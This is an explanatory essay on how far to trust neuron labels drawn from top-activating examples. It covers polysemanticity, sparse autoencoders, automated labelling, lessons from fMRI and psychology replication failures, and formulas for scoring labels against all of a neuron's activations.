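# How much to trust neuron explanations read off top-activating examples

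## How neurons are labelled from their top-activating examples

A neural network contains a very large number of small numerical units called neurons. Training determines what each neuron does, and interpretability researchers try to work it out afterwards. One of the most common methods is to give a single neuron a short verbal label. The researcher records how strongly the neuron reacts to each of many thousands of inputs, looks at the handful that produce the strongest reactions, and writes down what they have in common, such as dogs, legal terms or the colour blue. Papers also call this label an explanation or a description.

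Labels based on top-activating examples now cover millions of network parts. Researchers use them to compare interpretability methods, look for biased or unsafe behaviour, and choose which part of a network to edit. But each label summarises everything a part does from only the few inputs that activate it most strongly, and lists of such inputs have misled careful researchers. How much to trust a label depends on what someone wants to conclude from it and which checks it has passed.

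### Units and activations

A network takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an image as a grid of pixel values. Each layer turns one list of numbers into the next, and the last layer gives the output. A neuron is one position in such a list. In the image network that the essay *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) mainly studies, each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer and replaces any negative result with zero. The resulting number is the neuron's activation for that input.

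Researchers can label directions as well as individual neurons. The activations of a layer with 512 neurons form a point in a 512-dimensional space, and any direction in that space also gives one number per input, a weighted sum of the neurons' activations. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses the word "unit" for a neuron, a direction, or a latent of a sparse autoencoder (explained below). A unit's activation is the number it gives for an input. On text, a unit has an activation at every token, and in many image networks it has one at every location in the picture, so researchers often take the maximum or the average to get a single number.

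### Why one neuron can respond to unrelated things

Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether cats and cars share some subtle visual property, they generated images that maximize the neuron's activation. The images contained eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no common element. Neurons like this are called polysemantic, and language models have them too. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A list of top-activating examples can hide some of what a polysemantic neuron responds to. If cat faces produce larger activations than cars do, for example, the ten strongest inputs may all be cats.

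The leading explanation for why one neuron responds to several properties is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more properties of its data than it has neurons, and so spreads each property over several neurons. This works as long as few of the properties occur together. Bricken and colleagues add a small calculation in which training favours a neuron with two meanings even without superposition. Suppose a single on-off neuron must help predict the next token, and the text is always in one of four equally common situations, A, B, C or D, each with its own correct next token. Training lowers the loss, here the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct token. If the neuron fires only in A, the network can be certain of the token in A but must guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for a loss of ¾ × ln 3, about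 0.82. If the neuron fires in both A and B, the network always has to guess between two tokens, for a lower loss of ln 2, about 0.69.

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to get cleaner units out of the same layer. In the version that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) built for *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, a small second network takes a layer's activations **x** and computes a list of latents, **c** = ReLU(M**x** + **b**), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and the list is usually longer than **x**. It then tries to rebuild the original as **x̂** = Mᵀ**c**. Training adjusts M and **b** to minimise

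‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + α‖**c**‖₁.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latents multiplied by a constant α. It pushes most latents to zero, so each input becomes a combination of a few active ones.

Bricken and colleagues rewrote a layer of 512 neurons as 4,096 latents in this way. One latent responds to Arabic script. When they searched the top twenty examples for each of the layer's neurons, they found only one Arabic example, so anyone reading neurons alone would have missed this latent. Latents are purer than neurons on average, but some still respond to several things. GPT-4 labelled one of the first five latents in one of Cunningham and colleagues' autoencoders as responding to the number 5 and, more weakly, to personal names and some nouns.

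### The procedure and its three forms

To label a neuron from its top-activating examples, a researcher runs a collection of inputs, called the probing dataset, through the network and records the neuron's activation on each one. The researcher then sorts the inputs by activation, keeps the top few, and names what they share. Methods differ mostly in who or what does the naming.

In the oldest form of this method, a person looks at the top-activating examples and names what they have in common. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) showed paid online workers the 60 images that most strongly activated a unit, cropped to the region responsible. The workers described a common theme in their own words, marked the images that did not fit it, and assigned the theme to one of six levels, from simple colours to whole scenes. Zhou and colleagues also planted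 three images that did not belong, to identify workers who were not paying attention. In each layer, around 60% of units had a theme that fitted more than three quarters of their images. This is a generous measure of how coherent the top images are, because the same worker chose the theme to suit the images and then judged how well they fitted it.

Reading lists by hand is slow, and two people may word the same theme differently. A search over a fixed list of concepts removes both problems. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, write the general form as

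ĉ = arg max over c in C of sim(f, c; D),

which means: from a set of concepts C, choose the one whose presence across the probing dataset D is most similar to the activations of the unit f. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, used images in which people had marked, pixel by pixel, where each of 1,197 visual concepts appears. For every unit they kept the image regions with the top 0.5% of activations and compared them with the regions marked for each concept. The measure of similarity was the area that the two share divided by the area that either covers. The best match became the label if this ratio exceeded 0.04, a low bar: the two regions may disagree over most of their combined area. The search also cannot return a concept that is missing from the list. One unit that a human annotator had labelled "horizontal lines" came out of the search as "crosswalk". Both fit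 a picture of a crosswalk, and they lead to different predictions about a picture of window blinds.

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) removed the need for hand-marked images. It uses CLIP, a pair of networks trained to give matching images and texts similar vectors, to compute how well each of 20,000 common English words fits each image in the probing dataset. It then records the neuron's activation on every image and picks the word whose fit across the images best matches those activations. Plain cosine similarity, which treats all images alike, did badly as a measure of this match, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron. The chosen measure weights each image by its probability of being among those that activate the neuron most strongly. So although the method records every activation, the most strongly activating images largely determine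 the label. For 500 randomly chosen neurons, human raters judged the labels a good match 65.5% of the time on average.

The most widely used method today has a language model write the labels. It began with *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), in which GPT-4 labelled the neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL. The pipeline, as described in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023), used a probing dataset of 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each. For each neuron, it kept the five excerpts with the highest activations, fewer than one in ten thousand, and listed their tokens with the activation beside each one. GPT-4 wrote a short description from this list, which was then scored by how well it predicted activations. According to OpenAI's announcement of the work, also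 titled *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, more than 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons received a label scoring at least 0.8, but the vast majority of labels scored poorly.

Pipelines for sparse autoencoders have kept this design but changed how the examples are chosen. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, recorded latents over ten million tokens and showed a language model 40 activating examples for each, at an estimated cost of $200 per million latents. When they compared sampling methods, labels from the top examples alone were concise and described those examples accurately, but often missed other inputs that activated the latent. Drawing examples evenly from all levels of activation sometimes gave labels too broad to be informative. Current pipelines still differ in which examples they use.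 The one in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) still writes each label from at most five top-activating samples, while the one in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses some of the lowest-activating documents as well as the highest. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, sort a neuron's activating text into clusters by meaning before describing them, and get labels that track the activations better than labels written in one pass.

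A language model will also produce a label for a list with no obvious theme. On Neuronpedia, a public website of units and their labels, one machine labeller worked from top tokens that included "Json", "Http", "Mut" (from "mutant") and "Jo" (from the name "Jojo"). In its working notes, it described them as the beginnings of technical terms, code elements and names. This is accurate, but it would also describe a great many other lists.

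### Three claims that one label can stand for

Someone who writes "Arabic script" beside a unit may mean any of three things, and they need different evidence.

1. The strongest inputs share a property. Here, the texts at the top of the list contain Arabic script.
2. The property predicts the activation over all inputs. The unit is active on Arabic script in general and inactive on other text.
3. The network uses the unit for that property. The unit's activation affects what the network does with Arabic script.

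A list of top examples gives direct evidence only about claim 1. The Arabic latent that Bricken and colleagues found shows how much claims 1 and 2 can differ in accuracy, even for a good label. Arabic script made up 98% of the tokens where the latent's activation was above 5, 81% of all tokens that activated it, and 25% of those where it was barely active. In a random sample of text, it also failed to fire on several instances of the Arabic prefix for "the", which activated a different latent. The top twenty examples would have shown almost none of these weak activations or misses.

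Oikarinen and colleagues give a toy case in which the top-activating examples cannot determine the label. A neuron is active on pictures of dogs and cats and inactive on a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. "Pet" and "animal" both fit every top picture. Only the pictures that leave the neuron inactive distinguish the two labels, and the procedure discards them. Yan and colleagues imagine a more serious case, in which a network detects pneumonia in chest X-rays and a neuron labelled "lung opacity" actually responds to markings particular to one hospital. If most of that hospital's patients have opaque lungs, the top-activating X-rays will show both the opacity and the markings.

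Claim 3 does not follow from claim 2 either. OpenAI's example is a neuron that activates on full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences, and a perfect description of when it activates would not distinguish the two. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, make the same distinction between a concept a neuron encodes and one the network uses. For a neuron labelled with certain years, they propose giving the model a prompt such as "The year after 2001 is", replacing the neuron's activation with its value from a prompt about another year, and checking whether the predicted year changes accordingly. There can also be evidence on claim 3 when claim 2 has no simple form. Paulo and colleagues report a latent whose activating inputs have no simple description, but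 switching it on makes the model produce words related to reputation.

Olah and colleagues make a fuller case for labelling certain neurons as curve detectors. They give seven arguments, only one of which relies on the images that most strongly activate the neurons. They test claim 2 with synthetic curves at many angles and with real images rotated step by step. For claim 3, they trace the weights leading out of the curve neurons and find that later neurons for circles and spirals use them in the expected way. They still allow that some other, rare kind of image might activate the same neurons.

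### Null hypotheses, p-values and effect sizes

Testing any of these claims means asking whether a result could have occurred even if the claim were false. The null hypothesis is the mundane explanation that a test is meant to rule out. Bau and colleagues tested a well-known one, that single neurons are no easier to interpret than random mixtures of neurons. If this were true, replacing the 256 units of a layer with random mixtures of them should have left the number of detectable concepts about the same, but the number fell by 80%.

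A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Many fields call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, compared language models with simple mechanical rules on a task used to grade labels. One rule did better than the language models on 523 of 1,001 runs. If each run were a coin toss, a split at least that uneven would occur 16% of the time, so p = 0.16 and the count gives little reason to prefer either. Another rule beat one of the language models on 312 runs and lost on 59, which gives a p of about 10⁻⁴². A p-value is valid only if the researcher chose the hypothesis before seeing the data. That condition fails when a label and its test come from the same list of top-activating examples.

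Effect size measures how large a difference is, regardless of how likely it is to have arisen by chance. Sometimes it is a plain quantity, such as the 80% drop above. To compare differences across different scales, researchers often use Cohen's d, which is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the individual values. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) follow the usual reading of 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. They compared label scores for three designs of sparse autoencoder on a small language model. The largest gap had an effect size of 0.44, but under another scoring method the effect size for the same two designs was 0.01.

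A small effect can have a very small p-value, because the p-value also depends on the amount of data. If a coin lands heads 51 times in 100 tosses, there is no reason to suspect bias (p = 0.92). With 51,000 heads in 100,000 tosses, the proportion of heads is the same, but p is below one in a billion. Probing datasets often contain millions of tokens, so even a nearly useless label can predict a unit's activations significantly better than chance.

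## What failed replications in psychology and neuroscience showed

Naming a unit after the inputs that activate it is like naming a brain region after the task that activates it, a common practice in brain imaging. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) divides the brain into tens or hundreds of thousands of small cubes, called voxels, and tracks blood oxygen in each as a rough measure of activity. From 2009 onwards, researchers in brain imaging and psychology found several ways a standard analysis could produce findings from noise, most of which have a close counterpart in labelling units. They also measured how common some of these problems were.

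### Thousands of tests and a dead salmon

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They tested each of 8,064 voxels for a difference between the photographs and periods of rest. At a threshold of p < 0.001, 16 voxels passed, and some formed a cluster inside the brain cavity. About eight voxels should pass that threshold by chance alone. Neighbouring voxels also share noise, so false positives tend to come in clumps that look like an active region. After correction for the number of tests, no voxel passed, even at much looser thresholds.

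In the full paper of the same title, Bennett and colleagues counted how often other researchers made this correction. In 2008, 74% of the relevant papers in the journal *NeuroImage* used it, but only 9 of 42 researchers at one conference poster session did.

The original scans no longer exist, so Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) scanned a second dead salmon for *Go Figure*, this time in front of a flashing checkerboard. Clusters again appeared before correction and disappeared after it. Taylor and colleagues note that people often cite the first salmon study as proof that fMRI is unreliable, which it was not meant to show. They attribute this misreading to the study's only brain image, which shows the uncorrected clusters, while only the text reports that none remained after correction.

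OpenAI labelled the neurons of a language model that has 307,200 of them. Testing each neuron for a link with flattery at p < 0.001 should produce about 307 hits even if none of them has anything to do with flattery. Trying many labels on each neuron multiplies the number of tests. Matching the 256 units of one layer against Bau and colleagues' 1,197 visual concepts takes 306,432 comparisons.

### Circular analysis

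Circular analysis, or selecting a result and measuring its strength on the same data, inflates the measured strength of real effects as well as false ones. Correcting for the number of tests limits how many false findings are accepted, but it does not make the measured strength of the remaining findings accurate.

Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, noticed the problem because some published correlations between brain activity and traits such as proneness to anxiety looked too high, reaching 0.96. Noise in either measurement weakens a correlation. If personality scores correlate at about 0.8 when the same people take the test twice, and repeated measurements of brain activity correlate at about 0.7, then even a perfect underlying link should give a correlation of only √(0.8 × 0.7), just under 0.75.

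Vul and colleagues asked how the correlations in 55 papers had been calculated, and received answers about 53. In 28 of these, the researchers had picked out the voxels that correlated strongly with the trait, then reported the correlation in those voxels using the same data. Vul and colleagues simulated this procedure on pure noise, with ten people and 10,000 voxels, and it produced very high correlations and convincing scatterplots. They also searched the prices of 3,315 stocks over ten trading days and found a set that correlated at −0.87 with the temperature on an Alaskan island.

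The error was common outside personality research too. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, examined all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008 and found at least one circular analysis in 57. They do not think that all 57 are wrong in their main claims, and one of their demonstrations shows why. They used scans of people who were looking at pictures of objects and judging either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. When they used all the data to choose which voxels to study, a simple classifier could identify both the category of object and the type of judgement from those voxels with over 90% accuracy, but it did just as well on random numbers. When they chose the voxels from separate data, accuracy fell to chance for the random numbers and the type of judgement, but only to about 75% for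 the category of object, which was still significant. The circular analysis had hidden the difference between a real effect and one for which there was no evidence.

Strict correction for multiple tests does not prevent this. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that responded equally to two conditions, A and B, and selected its voxels by how much more they responded to A than to a third condition. Even with proper correction at the selection stage, the region appeared to respond significantly more to A than to B in 20 of 100 simulations, where a valid test would give about five.

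Unlike a brain scan, a network has no measurement noise, since it gives the same activation every time it receives the same input. Chance still affects labels through which inputs happen to be in the probing dataset. Twenty top-activating texts may share a property by coincidence, and a label written from them will fit them whether or not it fits anything else. Checking the label on the same twenty texts is therefore circular. Scoring 10,000 labels and showing the best fifty with their scores from that run is also circular, because some of the fifty will have scored well through a lucky sample of text. Vul and colleagues' remedy of selecting on one half of the data and measuring on the other works in both cases.

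### Undisclosed flexibility

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, used accepted methods to support a claim that could not be true. They played 20 students either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track, and reported that hearing the Beatles song made students nearly a year and a half younger (p = 0.04). The numbers were real, but they had left out that 34 students had taken part, that some had heard a third song, and that the team had analysed the data after roughly every ten students without deciding in advance when to stop. They had also adjusted for the age of each student's father, one of many things they had asked about. Without that adjustment, p was 0.33.

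Simmons and colleagues call such choices researcher degrees of freedom. In their simulations of experiments with no real effect, being able to choose between two outcome measures raised the false positive rate from 5% to 9.5%. A researcher who could also add ten more people per group, adjust for gender and drop one of three conditions got a false positive 60.7% of the time. Simmons and colleagues don't attribute this to dishonesty, because when several choices are defensible, researchers easily persuade themselves that the one that gave a significant result was the right one.

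Someone labelling a unit has at least as many choices. They can pick the probing dataset, read five top examples or sixty, rank texts by maximum or average activation, and set aside an example that looks odd. Four datasets, three list lengths and two ranking methods already make 24 analyses. If each had an independent 5% chance of a false success, the chance of at least one false success would be 71%. The analyses overlap, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5%.

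Wording the label adds another choice, and nobody can count how many options were tried. A person who considers "legal terms", then "formal writing", and settles on "obligations" has tried at least three hypotheses but usually writes down only the last. Simmons and colleagues rejected correction formulas as a cure for flexible analysis for a similar reason, because using one requires knowing how many things the researcher tried.

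### One hundred replications

In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies from the 2008 issues of three psychology journals. Before running each study, the replication team sought comments on its protocol from the original researchers and registered the protocol publicly. Of the original studies, 97% had reported significant results, but only 36% of the replications did. The average effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.40 to 0.20.

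A failed replication does not prove the original finding was false, since the second study may have missed a real effect by chance or differed in some way that mattered. Pooling each original result with its replication left 68% of the effects statistically significant, although this assumes that the original results were unbiased. Strong original evidence, such as a very low p-value, predicted replication success better than either team's experience or expertise did.

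Journals prefer significant results, so the effects they publish tend to be overestimates. Interpretability papers often select in a similar way, by displaying the units with the clearest labels. Such a unit may well fit its label, as Bricken and colleagues' Arabic latent mostly does, but it is weak evidence about the thousands of units the paper did not display. To learn about those, a researcher could draw a hundred labels at random, fix a test and a pass mark in advance, and count how many pass on new text.

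### Wrong assumptions in shared software

In *Cluster failure*, Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016) tested the software that most fMRI researchers relied on. They ran 3 million random group analyses on scans of resting people, treating the scans as if the people had been doing a task. Any effect of the imaginary task was a false positive, and the software was supposed to limit these to 5% of analyses. Tests on clusters of voxels exceeded that limit, though tests on individual voxels stayed within it. Reimers (2016), in *Are FMRI Data Analysis Methods Reliable?*, quotes a worst case of 70% for the cluster tests.

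A cluster test checks whether a clump of active voxels is larger than noise would produce. The software used a model in which the similarity between the noise in two voxels falls off with distance along a particular curve. In real scans the similarity extends over longer distances, so noise forms larger clumps than the model predicts. A reply, *Analysis of family-wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, argues that the tests fail only when researchers set a low threshold for including voxels in a cluster, and that this was already well known. Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018) answered this and other criticisms in *Cluster failure revisited*.

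The original paper also seemed to cast doubt on 40,000 studies, roughly the whole field. Nichols withdrew that implication in *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), a post on the blog of his research group, NISOX. He later estimated, according to Discover magazine's article *Cluster Failure*, that about 10% of the studies were at high risk from the faulty cluster tests and that another 33% had made no correction for multiple comparisons. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* cites a similar figure for uncorrected studies, 41% of 241 published from 2007 to 2012. So the elementary error shown in the salmon study, making no correction, was probably several times more common than the subtler error in the cluster tests.

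People who label neurons make a similar faulty assumption, that every token is a separate piece of evidence. A neuron that responds to football might activate on 300 tokens of one match report, but those tokens are closer to one independent example than to 300. A test that treats them as independent will give a p-value that is far too small. Counting documents instead of tokens avoids most of the problem.

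### Seventy teams, one dataset

Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave about 70 teams the same brain scans of people gambling and asked for yes-or-no answers to nine hypotheses about particular brain regions. The teams disagreed substantially on most of the hypotheses. The study is often cited as evidence that fMRI analysis is unreliable, but Taylor and colleagues point out that most of the teams' brain maps looked alike before a significance threshold was applied, and differed mainly in strength. A small difference in strength was enough to move a region across the threshold and change a team's answer. In their own analysis of the data, Taylor and colleagues found that leaving out one person could reduce the number of significant clusters by 25%.

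They also show four versions of one brain map that look identical once a threshold hides the weaker results. Without the threshold, both sides of the brain respond in one version, the two sides respond in opposite directions in another, only one side responds in a third, and the fourth is probably noise.

A list of top-activating examples hides weaker results in the same way, and usually far more of them. Taylor and colleagues recommend fading the weaker parts of a brain map instead of deleting them. For a unit, this would mean showing examples from every level of activation. Their result is also a reason not to compare labels by wording alone, since two people may write "contracts" and "legal terms" for the same unit and still make almost the same predictions about when it activates.

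### Where the comparison with brains breaks down

Neural networks are much easier to study than brains. A researcher can rerun the same network at will, record every unit and collect new text with little effort. To check their methods for false positives, neuroscientists had to use scans of a dead salmon and of people at rest. A researcher studying a network can give the same architecture random weights and see what a method finds when training has put nothing there. Méloux and colleagues, in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), point out that few sciences can make such comparisons so easily.

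Small samples caused much of the trouble in psychology, but probing datasets are rarely small, so the greater danger is a comparison with the wrong baseline. Suppose a unit labelled "legal terms" really responds to any formal writing. The label will do far better than chance on a random sample of text, because legal text is formal and most other text is not. Only a comparison with formal writing on other subjects would expose the mistake. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, estimates that this problem has affected more than 3,000 neuroscience studies in a decade, because researchers did not test their proposed discoveries against models that already included the known facts.

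Networks are easy to rerun, which makes selective reporting easier than in psychology. An interpretability researcher can try ten datasets in a day and report one, while a psychologist has to recruit participants for each new sample. A study of one trained network also has plenty of inputs but a sample size of one for any claim about networks in general.

### Leavitt and Morcos's case for falsifiable claims

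Leavitt and Morcos argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) that interpretability relied too much on pictures that feel like explanations. They wanted researchers to turn the intuitions behind the pictures into hypotheses that an experiment could disprove. One of their two case studies is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues had reset a network's weights and found that many saliency methods still gave nearly the same map. The maps often resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines shapes without using the network, and they looked sensible because people also find edges important.

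The other case study is the labelling of single neurons. Leavitt and Morcos warn that top-activating images encourage people to assume that the images represent everything the neuron does, that the neuron handles a distinct part of the network's task, and that it is typical of the network. The experiments they review give mixed support for the second assumption, so an accurate label does not show that a network needs the neuron. Morcos and colleagues (2018) removed neurons from networks and found that those responding selectively to one class of input were no more important than the others. Dalvi and colleagues (2019) found that neurons selective for linguistic properties were more important. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) removed a well-known "sentiment neuron" from a language model, with little effect on how well the model detected sentiment. Leavitt and Morcos had also trained networks with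 a penalty on selective neurons, and these performed about as well, sometimes better.

They show what they want instead by improving one hypothesis in steps. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN [deep neural network] function" is too vague for any result to contradict it. "If selectivity matters, we should find selective neurons" could be false, but finding some would prove little. A better version predicts that removing selective neurons will lower the network's accuracy. The strongest predicts that removing curve neurons will lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to how selective the neurons are. It also includes a rival hypothesis, that the network relies more on directions spread across many neurons, which would be favoured if removing such a direction lowered accuracy more.

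The same steps work for a neuron's label. "This unit represents legal language" is vague, and many units have top examples that contain legal terms, for many different reasons. A stronger claim would predict that, on new text, the unit activates more on contracts than on equally formal medical reports, and that switching it off harms the network's predictions more on the contracts than on the reports.

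Leavitt and Morcos also urged researchers to study patterns spread across neurons, and sparse autoencoders have since made this routine. But researchers still label the autoencoders' latents from selected examples, so the warning about unrepresentative examples applies there too.

### Four ways an explanation can fail

Méloux and colleagues separate four problems that people often lump together as fragility. The examples in the right-hand column apply them to labels.

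| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Example for a label |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on the particular data, random seed or settings, or on an uncorrected number of tests | Another sample of text gives a different top twenty and a different label |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly | A single theme for a neuron that responds to cats and cars |
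| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | "Pet" and "animal" both fit every top-activating picture |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The researcher measures one thing and makes a claim about another | Measuring what activates a unit and claiming that the network uses it for that purpose |

In one demonstration, researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through BERT, a language model, after giving it random weights. Some of its internal activity correlated significantly with whether a review was positive when they didn't correct for the number of tests. A correction should remove these correlations. But a small classifier trained on the activations could also predict the sentiment to some extent, and this wasn't due to chance. The words of a review carry information about its sentiment, and some of that information survives a pass through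 a random network. The classifier's success therefore doesn't show that the network computes sentiment.

Ordinary statistics can deal with estimation error, and randomized baselines can deal with much of the mismatch. Méloux and colleagues consider non-identifiability the deeper problem, because different explanations can fit the same observations equally well but disagree about new cases. They acknowledge that identifiability is so far only an analogy in interpretability, since the field has not yet stated its questions as formal statistical problems. The problem is often easier to solve for a single label than for an account of a whole network, because one well-chosen input can separate two rival labels, though someone has to think of the rival label first.

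### Which reforms carry over

Psychology responded to its failures with preregistration, registered reports, larger samples and explicit corrections for multiple comparisons. Preregistration means publicly recording the hypothesis and planned analysis before seeing the data. In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before anyone knows the results, so negative results still appear. The Open Science Collaboration's registered protocols left little room for undisclosed choices. This may partly explain why 97% of the original studies had significant results but only 36% of the replications did, though the journals' preference for significant results would have caused some of that fall anyway.

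Simmons and colleagues proposed disclosure rules that require authors to decide in advance when to stop collecting data, list every variable and condition, and report results with and without any exclusions or adjustments. They reprinted their Beatles study with the missing details restored and judged that version nearly impossible to publish. They also asked for at least 20 observations per condition. A 2012 article nevertheless cited the paper as a reason to avoid a large sample, and Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) quote that passage at the start of their retrospective on the paper.

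For neuron labels, disclosure and preregistration will usually help more than larger samples. A preregistration can be short, giving only the label's exact wording, the dataset, how activations will be ranked or averaged, the score and the pass mark. It offers less protection than in psychology because the network already exists, so researchers could have run the test before registering it. Using text published after the registration, or letting someone else choose the inputs, removes most of that doubt.

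Simmons and colleagues also warn against relying on conceptual replications, which test the same idea with a different method, because researchers can still choose whichever conditions and measures work. Repeating the labelling procedure on a second dataset to get a "related" label has the same weakness, since the researcher decides what counts as related. An exact replication keeps the label and the scoring rule fixed and changes only the inputs.

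## Scoring a label against all of a neuron's activations

An exact replication needs a fixed scoring rule, and several popular rules give high scores to bad labels. Oikarinen and colleagues showed that 19 published scoring methods share one basic form. Each compares the unit's activations across the probing dataset with marks for whether each input fits the label. The methods differ in who or what supplies the marks, which inputs they use, and which formula turns the activations and marks into a score.

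### Recall, precision and ways to combine them

Suppose a researcher has labelled a unit "legal terms" and runs 1,000,000 sentences through the network. The unit activates on 1,000 of them. The label fits 20,000 of the sentences, and the unit activates on 900 of those.

| | Unit active | Unit inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the label | 900 | 19,100 | 20,000 |
| Does not fit | 100 | 979,900 | 980,000 |
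| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of the unit's activating inputs that fit the label, here 900 / 1,000 = 0.90. Precision is the share of inputs fitting the label that activate the unit, here 900 / 20,000 = 0.045. So most sentences that activate the unit contain legal terms, but more than 95% of sentences with legal terms don't activate it. The unit might respond only to indemnity clauses, for instance.

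F1 combines the two into one number, their harmonic mean, which is low whenever either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) ≈ 0.09.

Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of inputs that both fit the label and activate the unit, divided by the number that do at least one of these. Here it is 900 / 20,100, or about 0.045. F1 and IoU give different scores but always rank labels in the same order. Bau and colleagues used IoU on image regions with a cut-off of 0.04, which a label as poor as this one would have passed.

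All of these measures need a threshold above which the unit counts as active. Correlation avoids the threshold by using the activations themselves:

r = (1/n) Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)(cᵢ − c̄) / (σₐ σ_c),

where aᵢ is the activation on input i, cᵢ is 1 if the input fits the label and 0 if it does not, ā and c̄ are the averages of the two lists, and σₐ and σ_c are their standard deviations. If the "legal terms" unit has the same activation on all 1,000 of its sentences and zero on the rest, r is about 0.20.

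Some papers swap the names recall and precision. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the label as a prediction and the activation as the truth. Someone who treats the unit as a detector and the concept as the truth will swap the two names. In Bricken and colleagues' Arabic example, Arabic script made up 81% of the tokens that activated the latent. That is a recall of 0.81 in the terms used here, but a precision of 0.81 if the latent is treated as an Arabic detector. To tell which ratio a paper means, it is safest to check whether the denominator counts activating inputs or inputs that fit the label. F1, IoU and correlation are the same under both conventions.

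### Why top-activating examples measure only recall

The most common check on a label is to show people the top-activating examples and ask whether the label fits them. This measures recall, but counts only the top few inputs as active. It doesn't measure precision because it leaves out inputs that fit the label but don't activate the unit, so labelling every unit "text" would get a perfect score.

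In Oikarinen and colleagues' toy example, the unit that responds to pets is active on two dogs and a cat, and inactive on three other animals.

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose the correct label for a neuron is "pet". The broader label "animal" also gets perfect recall, and the narrower labels "dog" and "cat" also get perfect precision. Of the three metrics, only IoU is enough by itself to rank "pet" first.

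Both mistakes are common with real units. The label "cats" is too narrow for a unit that responds to cats and cars, and "birds" is too broad for one that responds only to birds in flight. EleutherAI, the research group behind Paulo and colleagues' labelling pipeline, gives the example of a latent that activates on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". "The word stop" is too broad for this latent, and "stop after don't" is too narrow.

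### Two tests that a scoring formula should pass

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the toy case into two general tests of scoring formulas. Both start with a unit whose correct concept is known, then change the list of inputs marked as fitting that concept. The missing-labels test erases half of the marks at random, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds marks to random inputs until the number of marks doubles, which imitates a label that is too broad. A useful formula should score both altered lists below the correct one.

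A formula passed if, in both tests, the score dropped by at least 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 for more than 90% of units. Oikarinen and colleagues ran the tests on real units from image and language models in eight settings, and on simulated units that matched a concept perfectly. Of 18 formulas, five passed, eleven failed and two gave inconclusive results. The table shows twelve of the formulas, with the share of real units for which the score dropped.

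| Formula | Missing labels | Extra labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | Pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | Pass |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 96% | 99% | Pass |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | Pass |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | Pass |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | Fail |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | Fail |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | Fail |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | Fail |
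| Difference in mean activation | 60% | 99% | Fail |
| Rank correlation | 64% | 49% | Fail |
| Correlation, top-and-random sampling | 88% | 60% | Fail |

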